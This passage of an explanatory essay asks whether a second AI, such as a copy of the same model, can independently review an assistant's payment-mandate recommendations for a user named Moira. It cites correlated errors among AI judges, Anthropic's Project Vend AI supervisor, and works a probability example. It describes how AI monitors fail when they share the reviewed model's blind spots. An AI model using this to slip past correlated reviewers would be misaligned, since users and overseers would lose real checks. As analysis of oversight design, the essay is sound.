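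A reviewer from a different company is therefore not automatically independent. Leading models' errors overlapped far less with those of small open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, but the group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone. The judges were comparing answers to test questions, not reviewing payment mandates, so the exact figures may not apply to Moira's case.

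Anthropic tried a related arrangement in the second phase of Project Vend, where an AI "CEO" supervised an AI agent running a small shop. The CEO cut discounts sharply but allowed many more refunds and store credits. The shop became profitable, but The Decoder also credits more powerful models and a more complex software design, so the profit is weak evidence of how well the supervisor worked.

Suppose a copy of Moira's assistant approves 90% of good mandates and only 20% of bad ones in a general test. Its approval looks as valuable as the careful owner's. But the bad mandates the assistant sends it are those whose faults the assistant missed. If the copy misses most of the same faults and approves 80% of these mandates, its approval raises the chance that a mandate is good from 50% to only about 53%, which is no better than Moira's own signature.

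The company should therefore test a reviewer on bad mandates that the assistant has recommended, because a general test can make a copy look much more useful than it is. The reviewer should also consider whether Moira needs the mandate at all, not just whether the draft is in order. A second AI that passed such a test, had her full records and was run by a company with nothing to gain could reasonably count as an independent adviser in fact, whatever a court called it. Its advice would still have to influence her decision. If she trusts the assistant so much that she skips the warning, the advice has not made her decision any freer.

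The same standard applies to human advisers. If Moira's accountant pastes the mandate into another copy of the assistant's model and forwards the answer, Moira has not received the human advice she paid for.
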